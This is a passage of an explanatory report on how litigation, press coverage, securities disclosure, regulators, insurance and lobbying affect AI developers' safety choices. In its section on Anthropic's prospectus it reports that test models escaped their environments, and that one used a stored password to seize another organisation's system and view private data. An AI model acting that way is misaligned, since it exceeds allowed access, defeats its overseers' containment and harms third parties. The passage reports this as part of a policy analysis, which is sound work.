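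Companies may have changed their products to prevent tougher rules. The day before Character.AI announced its ban, two US senators introduced a bill to bar AI companions for minors nationwide. But legislators were responding to the lawsuits, and Garcia campaigned for California's law. The suits may have changed products mainly by giving legislators and journalists specific deaths to cite, in which case litigation had a real effect, but one that is hard to separate from the effect of politics.

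Press coverage can prompt a developer to change a product without a lawsuit. On 14 August 2025 Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta deleted the passage, and two weeks later it said it would train its chatbots not to engage with teenagers on romance, suicide or eating disorders. It made that announcement three days after the Raines sued OpenAI, so their lawsuit may also have influenced it. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters, shortly before the trial in New Mexico's lawsuit against it over harm to children.

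xAI also moved before the first prominent lawsuit over its image tool. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X made its chatbot, Grok, undress people in photographs without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. On 14 January xAI said that it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Ashley St. Clair, a writer whose pictures users had altered, sued the next day. The restriction was also leaky. When Reuters reporters tested Grok soon afterwards, it produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts.

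Comparing companies that were sued with companies that were not doesn't support any simple account of how lawsuits affect products. OpenAI faced more suits over deaths than Google, DeepSeek or Moonshot, but its newer models did worse than theirs on the plain suicide prompts. Meta and xAI made changes when reporters and regulators exposed them. OpenAI had begun improving its models before its first suit, based partly on its own research. In March 2025 it published a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness and dependence.

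The best argument that liability had an effect is the timing and content of OpenAI's changes. OpenAI published its plans on the day the Raines sued, launched parental controls within five weeks, and focused on the kinds of harm the Raines described. But the suit, a federal inquiry, a Senate hearing and California's law all came within seven weeks, too close together to measure their separate effects. Only internal documents could show what OpenAI would have done without the suit, and no court has made them public yet.

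It is harder still to show that the changes saved lives. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide, which was more than a million people in October 2025. Altman has guessed that about 1,500 of the people who die by suicide each week may have talked to ChatGPT about it first. But OpenAI does not normally learn which users die, and people who confide in a chatbot may already be at higher risk. Researchers can count better answers, but nobody has published data linking those answers to fewer deaths.

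## What developers tell investors, insurers and lawmakers

OpenAI's internal reasons for changing ChatGPT are still mostly hidden, but developers also describe their legal risk to outsiders. Whether they have reason to make that risk sound large or small depends on the audience. Investors can sue a company for leaving out a danger, and insurers charge more if it admits one. Injured people who sue the company can quote what it told either group.

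### Anthropic's prospectus

Before a company sells shares to the public, it must publish a prospectus that lists the main risks to investors. If the prospectus misstates or omits an important fact, people who buy the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. An unnecessary warning does a company almost no harm, so companies include many. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Reuters counted about 94 pages of risk factors in it, according to Almazora (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate".

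A general warning is therefore weak evidence that managers are worried. Specific facts are better evidence because revealing them can hurt the company. The table draws on Almazora, Sellers' *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

| What Anthropic tells investors | Standard or specific? |
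|---|---|
| Injured people may sue for negligence, product liability or failure to warn | Standard for any developer |
| The law does not settle whether AI is a product or a service | Standard for any developer |
| A catastrophe could cause losses too large for the whole insurance industry | General, but unusual in a prospectus |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded information in October 2026 | Specific |
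| Four models broke out of their test environments and reached outside computers | Specific |
| The company put off training its next base model for more than a month | Specific |
| Some promises to cover other parties' losses have no upper limit | Specific |
| Insurance did not pay the whole $1.5 billion copyright settlement | Specific |

Anthropic also warns about its agents, which can work inside a customer's systems for days and could delete data or move money. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* lists questions the company considers open, including whether the law will treat AI systems like online platforms and whether an agent's action can bind the person who deployed it. Anthropic adds that the liability limits in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate".

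Despite these doubts, Anthropic sold agents for sensitive work. It launched a version of Claude for financial advisers in mid-September and added partners in the week it filed the prospectus. As a precaution, it says that people must still review investment recommendations and messages to clients, and it recommends a plan that keeps audit logs.

Anthropic's test failures show how securities law can lead a company to disclose facts that its injury lawyers might prefer to keep quiet. An error connected the test environments to the internet, and one early model found a stored password, took control of another organisation's system and viewed a person's private data. Almazora describes the failures as previously undisclosed. US courts have let shareholders sue companies that presented a danger as hypothetical after it had already happened, so Anthropic had a strong reason to disclose the failures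 before selling shares. It also told investors that it had suspended some cybersecurity tests, which prevents similar accidents but may leave it knowing less about what its models can do.

Legal strategy also affects what Anthropic writes about copyright. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that the company says courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright applies to training, and that it believes in good faith that its conduct is fair use. Good faith matters because the maximum damages are five times higher for wilful copying. If Anthropic told investors that it expected to lose, copyright owners could use the statement to argue that any later copying was wilful.

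Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic overstates or understates the danger to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz says that the company mentions this risk only briefly and tries to sound like a normal business. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that the company tells the public little about the risks to people other than investors. Much of this imbalance arises because securities law requires a company to describe risks to the people buying its shares.

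Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. In Ramakrishnan's example of a $200 billion catastrophe, a developer chooses the safest option if it has at least $37.5 billion to lose, so Anthropic no longer resembles his developer with $5 billion. But Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, and if it failed, its computing suppliers would compete with victims for its money.

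### The FTC's investigation

The FTC sent Anthropic a civil investigative demand, similar to a subpoena, for material on consumer protection, privacy and product safety. CBS News reported that OpenAI received one too. Axios reported later in October that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic had said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models.

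The agency enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation, but it can seek an order that controls the company's conduct, often for 20 years, and fines if the company breaks the order. The investigation may therefore affect Anthropic's products more than its finances. The ban is also vague, since nobody has defined what makes a chatbot unfair.

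In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea that agents "break loose" by themselves, according to Free Press Journal, and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. He also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result that nobody foresaw. His remarks express his own view and do not bind a court, and they leave open how responsibility would be divided between developer and user.

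### What other listed companies disclose

Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have for several years given shareholders general warnings that AI could damage their reputations or lead to lawsuits. These warnings resemble the standard parts of Anthropic's prospectus. Meta was more specific about social media, telling investors in January 2026 that trials that year over young users might result in a "material loss". In August it agreed to pay most of the states up to $17.1 billion.

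Accounting rules help explain why such warnings come late. An American company must record a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. If a loss is only reasonably possible, the company must disclose it but can say that it cannot estimate the amount. Unsettled law makes the outcome and the amount hard to predict, so a large potential liability can stay out of a company's reported profits for years. Executives whose pay depends on those profits or on the share price may give the liability too little weight.

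### How insurance could change a developer's care

An insurer can make a developer more careful by charging it less when it takes precautions, inspecting its work, or refusing to cover dangerous releases. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company has less reason to be careful when someone else pays for the harm.

Ramakrishnan's figures illustrate both effects. The developer in his example has $5 billion and might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Without insurance, it chooses the basic safety regime. If a new law limited damages to $30 billion and required the developer to insure the full amount, a fair premium would equal the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by $30 billion. The table gives costs in millions of dollars and excludes the insurer's expenses and profit.

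| Safety regime | Cost of the regime | Fair premium | Total if the premium reflects the regime | Total if the premium is fixed at 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Basic | 10 | 300 | 310 | 610 |
| Advanced | 50 | 150 | 200 | 650 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 30 | 230 | 800 |

If the insurer can check which precautions the developer takes, the developer chooses the advanced regime, which is safer than the one it would choose without insurance. If the insurer can't check and charges everyone the same, the developer takes no precautions. If the insurer then made the developer pay the first $5 billion of any damages, the developer would return to the basic regime, since it would have as much to lose as it did without insurance.

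The example also shows why a developer might not buy enough insurance voluntarily. Without insurance, the developer pays $60 million for the basic regime and its own expected losses. With full cover, its cheapest option costs $200 million, because the premium pays for harm that victims would otherwise bear.

Insurance can only transfer liability that already exists. If courts are unlikely to hold developers responsible for a certain kind of harm, an insurer expects to pay little for it and has little reason to demand precautions against it. When the law is unsettled, insurers must estimate how courts will rule as well as how often accidents will happen, so they may charge more or refuse cover.

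### What insurers will cover

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude losses from AI. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to almost any use of the technology. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

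Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers do not mention AI in their policies, which could lead to disputes when customers make claims. CSIS warns in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers seem ready to exclude some or all uses of AI when policies come up for renewal. It argues that this would waste a chance to spread safer practices, since businesses adopt precautions to get lower premiums.

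These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. A hospital that can't insure its use of a chatbot may use it less, which reduces the amount of risky activity. Or it may ask the developer to accept the risk. If the developer agrees, more liability moves to a company that may also have trouble insuring itself.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in 2025, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true amount was much lower. The sources all agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Even $300 million was only a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. Anthropic tells investors that its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may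 not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers lacked the capacity to cover model providers and could not afford a mistake that caused many losses at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim. If the claims are independent, it can expect about 100 and will rarely get fewer than 80 or more than 120. If all the customers use the same model and a single flaw would make them all claim, the average is still 100, but the insurer has a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 10,000.

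The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims, and had discussed creating its own insurance company, known as a captive. Either plan would help pay victims, but neither would give an outsider a reason to inspect OpenAI's safety work, and such inspection is the main way that insurance could make the company more careful.

Anthropic's prospectus also mentions the rising cost of directors' and officers' insurance, which protects a company's leaders when people sue them personally. Higher premiums may make a board pay attention to legal risk. But for a company of Anthropic's size, even a large increase would be small compared with the profit from releasing a model early.

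Developers have a reason to understate their risks to insurers, because that lowers the premium. An insurer can refuse to pay if it discovers that the customer lied about something important, which limits the temptation. These conversations could reveal more than a prospectus does about how a developer rates its own risks, but they are normally confidential.

### When insurance reduces risk: Trout's analysis

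*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out conditions under which insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. Trout first looks for reasons why companies are too careless without insurance. If the market and the courts already make them careful, an insurer has little to correct. He then asks whether insurers can make companies safer by enough to outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates.

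Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that injure people other than a company's customers, where companies face less pressure from customers and their leaders are most likely to misjudge the risk. He sees less potential for insurance to reduce ordinary product accidents, since companies already lose sales if they hurt their own customers. He argues that frontier AI developers underinvest in safety research because it costs money upfront and rivals share the benefits. They are also racing for market share, and many are young companies whose founders may be overconfident. An AI accident on the scale of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, but each developer would bear only part of that harm.

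He accepts that insurers often fail to make customers safer. Some charge too little to win business, and others encourage companies to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

Trout therefore opposes a broad requirement to buy ordinary insurance. He wants a law that makes the leading developers insure against catastrophes, encourages a specialised insurer, and stops developers from relying on a captive insurer that serves only its owner. He would prefer the specialised insurer to be a mutual, owned by its customers. He also thinks insurance works best if the law makes one party responsible for the harm regardless of fault, which would remove much of the legal uncertainty.

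*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) makes a similar case for a mutual that enforces standards, reviews incidents and funds shared safety research. Because members would pay for one another's disasters, each would have reason to object if a rival acted recklessly. They would also share an interest in lenient standards that let them all release models quickly. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Dattani co-founded, so both have a commercial interest in AI insurance. Trout says the company did not fund his research.

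Nuclear power offers a precedent. American law requires the operators of large reactors to buy $500 million of insurance per site and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, less than a tenth of the cost of the catastrophe in Ramakrishnan's example. An AI insurer that covered only part of such a loss could still improve safety if it could identify useful precautions and refuse to cover developers that did not take them.

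### Promises to business customers

Developers tell business customers that they can use AI without worrying much about copyright. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to indemnify business customers, or cover their legal losses, if copyright owners successfully sued them over what its AI assistants produced. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises by the end of that year.

Suppose a model would save a company $1 million, but the company fears a 5% chance of losing $30 million in a copyright suit. Its expected loss of $1.5 million exceeds the savings, so it does not buy. If the developer thinks the chance is only 1%, it can offer an indemnity at an expected cost of $300,000 and make the sale. Both sides are better off if the developer is right. The legal uncertainty also no longer limits how many businesses use the model.

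A developer that indemnifies its customers takes on a concentrated risk, because one appeals court ruling could affect all of them at once. A thousand such indemnities could cost almost nothing or up to $30 billion. Offering one can therefore be a sign that the developer is confident in its legal position, but a developer with doubts might still offer one because it wants to grow quickly or because its rivals' offers put pressure on it.

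Indemnities can also encourage customers to take some care. Microsoft's applies only to customers that use its content filters, and OpenAI's excludes customers that ignore its safety features or should have known that the output was infringing. But these copyright promises do not cover people injured by a chatbot. OpenAI's consumer terms try to limit its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous year. OpenAI thus accepts some legal risk for businesses that might otherwise refuse to buy, and tries to leave more of it with individual users.

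### What OpenAI argues in court

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", which could defeat the strict liability claims. Another possible defence it describes is that the usual test for defective design doesn't work for a language model, because nobody can trace an answer to a particular piece of programming. Plaintiffs can reply that the developer chose how to train the model and which behaviour to reward, even if it didn't write each answer.

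In its November 2025 reply to the Raine family, OpenAI attributed Adam's death at least partly to his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. It pointed out that its terms barred people under 18 from using the chatbot without a parent's consent, prohibited its use for self-harm, and told users not to rely on its answers as their only source of truth. It also said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

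The misuse defence is weaker if OpenAI could have foreseen the misuse. OpenAI had tested its models on self-harm and estimated that more than a million users a week showed signs of planning or intending suicide, so it would have trouble calling such conversations unforeseeable. The terms of use also have limits, because California law lets minors cancel most contracts and a bystander whom a user attacks never agreed to the terms.

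These arguments are weak evidence of what OpenAI's managers believe. A defendant may lose a defence by failing to raise it early, so its lawyers usually include every plausible one. Lawyers also have a reason to play down the company's control over its product, whereas sales staff may emphasise the product's safety and reliability. The defences could still affect the company's behaviour, because if a court accepts that terms of use move responsibility to the user, a developer can reduce its liability by writing stricter terms instead of building a safer product.

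### What developers ask of lawmakers

Developers have mostly asked lawmakers for narrower liability, but they disagree on how much liability they should face. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and would have let the state's attorney general sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it.

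Anthropic at first asked lawmakers to amend the bill so that the state could intervene before any harm only in limited cases, such as when a company had no safety plan or lied about the one it had. Under its proposal, if a catastrophe happened, courts would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

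Anthropic's proposal would have kept the threat of damages while giving developers more freedom before any harm occurred. That is a reasonable way to regulate a technology when nobody knows which safeguards work best, but it works only if developers can pay for a catastrophe and take the threat seriously. The proposal would also have rewarded companies that wrote good safety plans, which Anthropic had already begun to do.

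In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government that would protect participating companies from liability and from some state rules. Google argued separately that a developer often can't see or control how others use its model, and so should not be responsible for their misuse of it. This argument is weaker when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can cut off an attacker.

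A 2026 Illinois proposal, Senate Bill 3444, would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer must publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. WIRED reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill because, OpenAI said, it focused on reducing serious harm while keeping the technology available. Anthropic opposed it, and one of its officials said that a transparency law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

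Under such a law, a developer that published its reports and avoided recklessness would owe no damages for a catastrophe caused by ordinary carelessness. In Calfee and Craswell's terms, the chance of liability would fall almost to zero across a wide range of risky behaviour. The developer would still risk harm to its reputation and its own losses, but the threat of damages would no longer give it a reason to do more than the law required.

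OpenAI's support for the bill suggests that it attaches some value to avoiding liability for catastrophes, since a company certain it would never have to pay damages would gain little from legal protection. But supporting a bill takes little money or effort, so OpenAI may have done so even if it considers the risk small. Anthropic's opposition also took little money or effort, and it helped the company's reputation for safety.

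Anthropic was still asking for regulation in late November 2026. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, reports that the company delayed training its next model and called for mandatory checks on AI. Companies can have mixed motives for such requests, because rules that apply to everyone make caution less of a competitive disadvantage but can also burden smaller rivals. When talking to lawmakers, developers who want protection from liability have a reason to exaggerate how much it would slow innovation, and those who want rules that suit them have a reason to exaggerate how dangerous AI is.

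### Reasons for delaying or restricting models

When Anthropic has publicly held back a model, it has usually given a safety or security reason. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. In April 2026 it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The training delay that it disclosed in its prospectus gave it time to better protect the model's weights from theft.

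Fear of liability could still have contributed to each decision. A catastrophe would injure people and expose the company to lawsuits, so the same precaution reduces both risks. Anthropic's lawyers would also have a reason to prefer an explanation about safety, since it would sound better to a jury than one about saving money.

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if tests show a problem, and that this could hurt its position against rivals, according to EconoTimes. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company will not slow down frontier development on its own. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, its published plan for handling dangerous capabilities, lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A developer with such a policy could lower its precautions because of a competitor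 even if its own legal risk had not changed.

The frameworks can also create legal risk. California's Senate Bill 53 lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a violation, including when a large developer does not follow its own published framework. A company can reduce that risk by keeping its promises or by making them vaguer. A $1 million penalty is small for a frontier developer, but a broken promise could be more expensive in an injury suit. Plaintiffs could use it to argue that the company had ignored its own safety standards.
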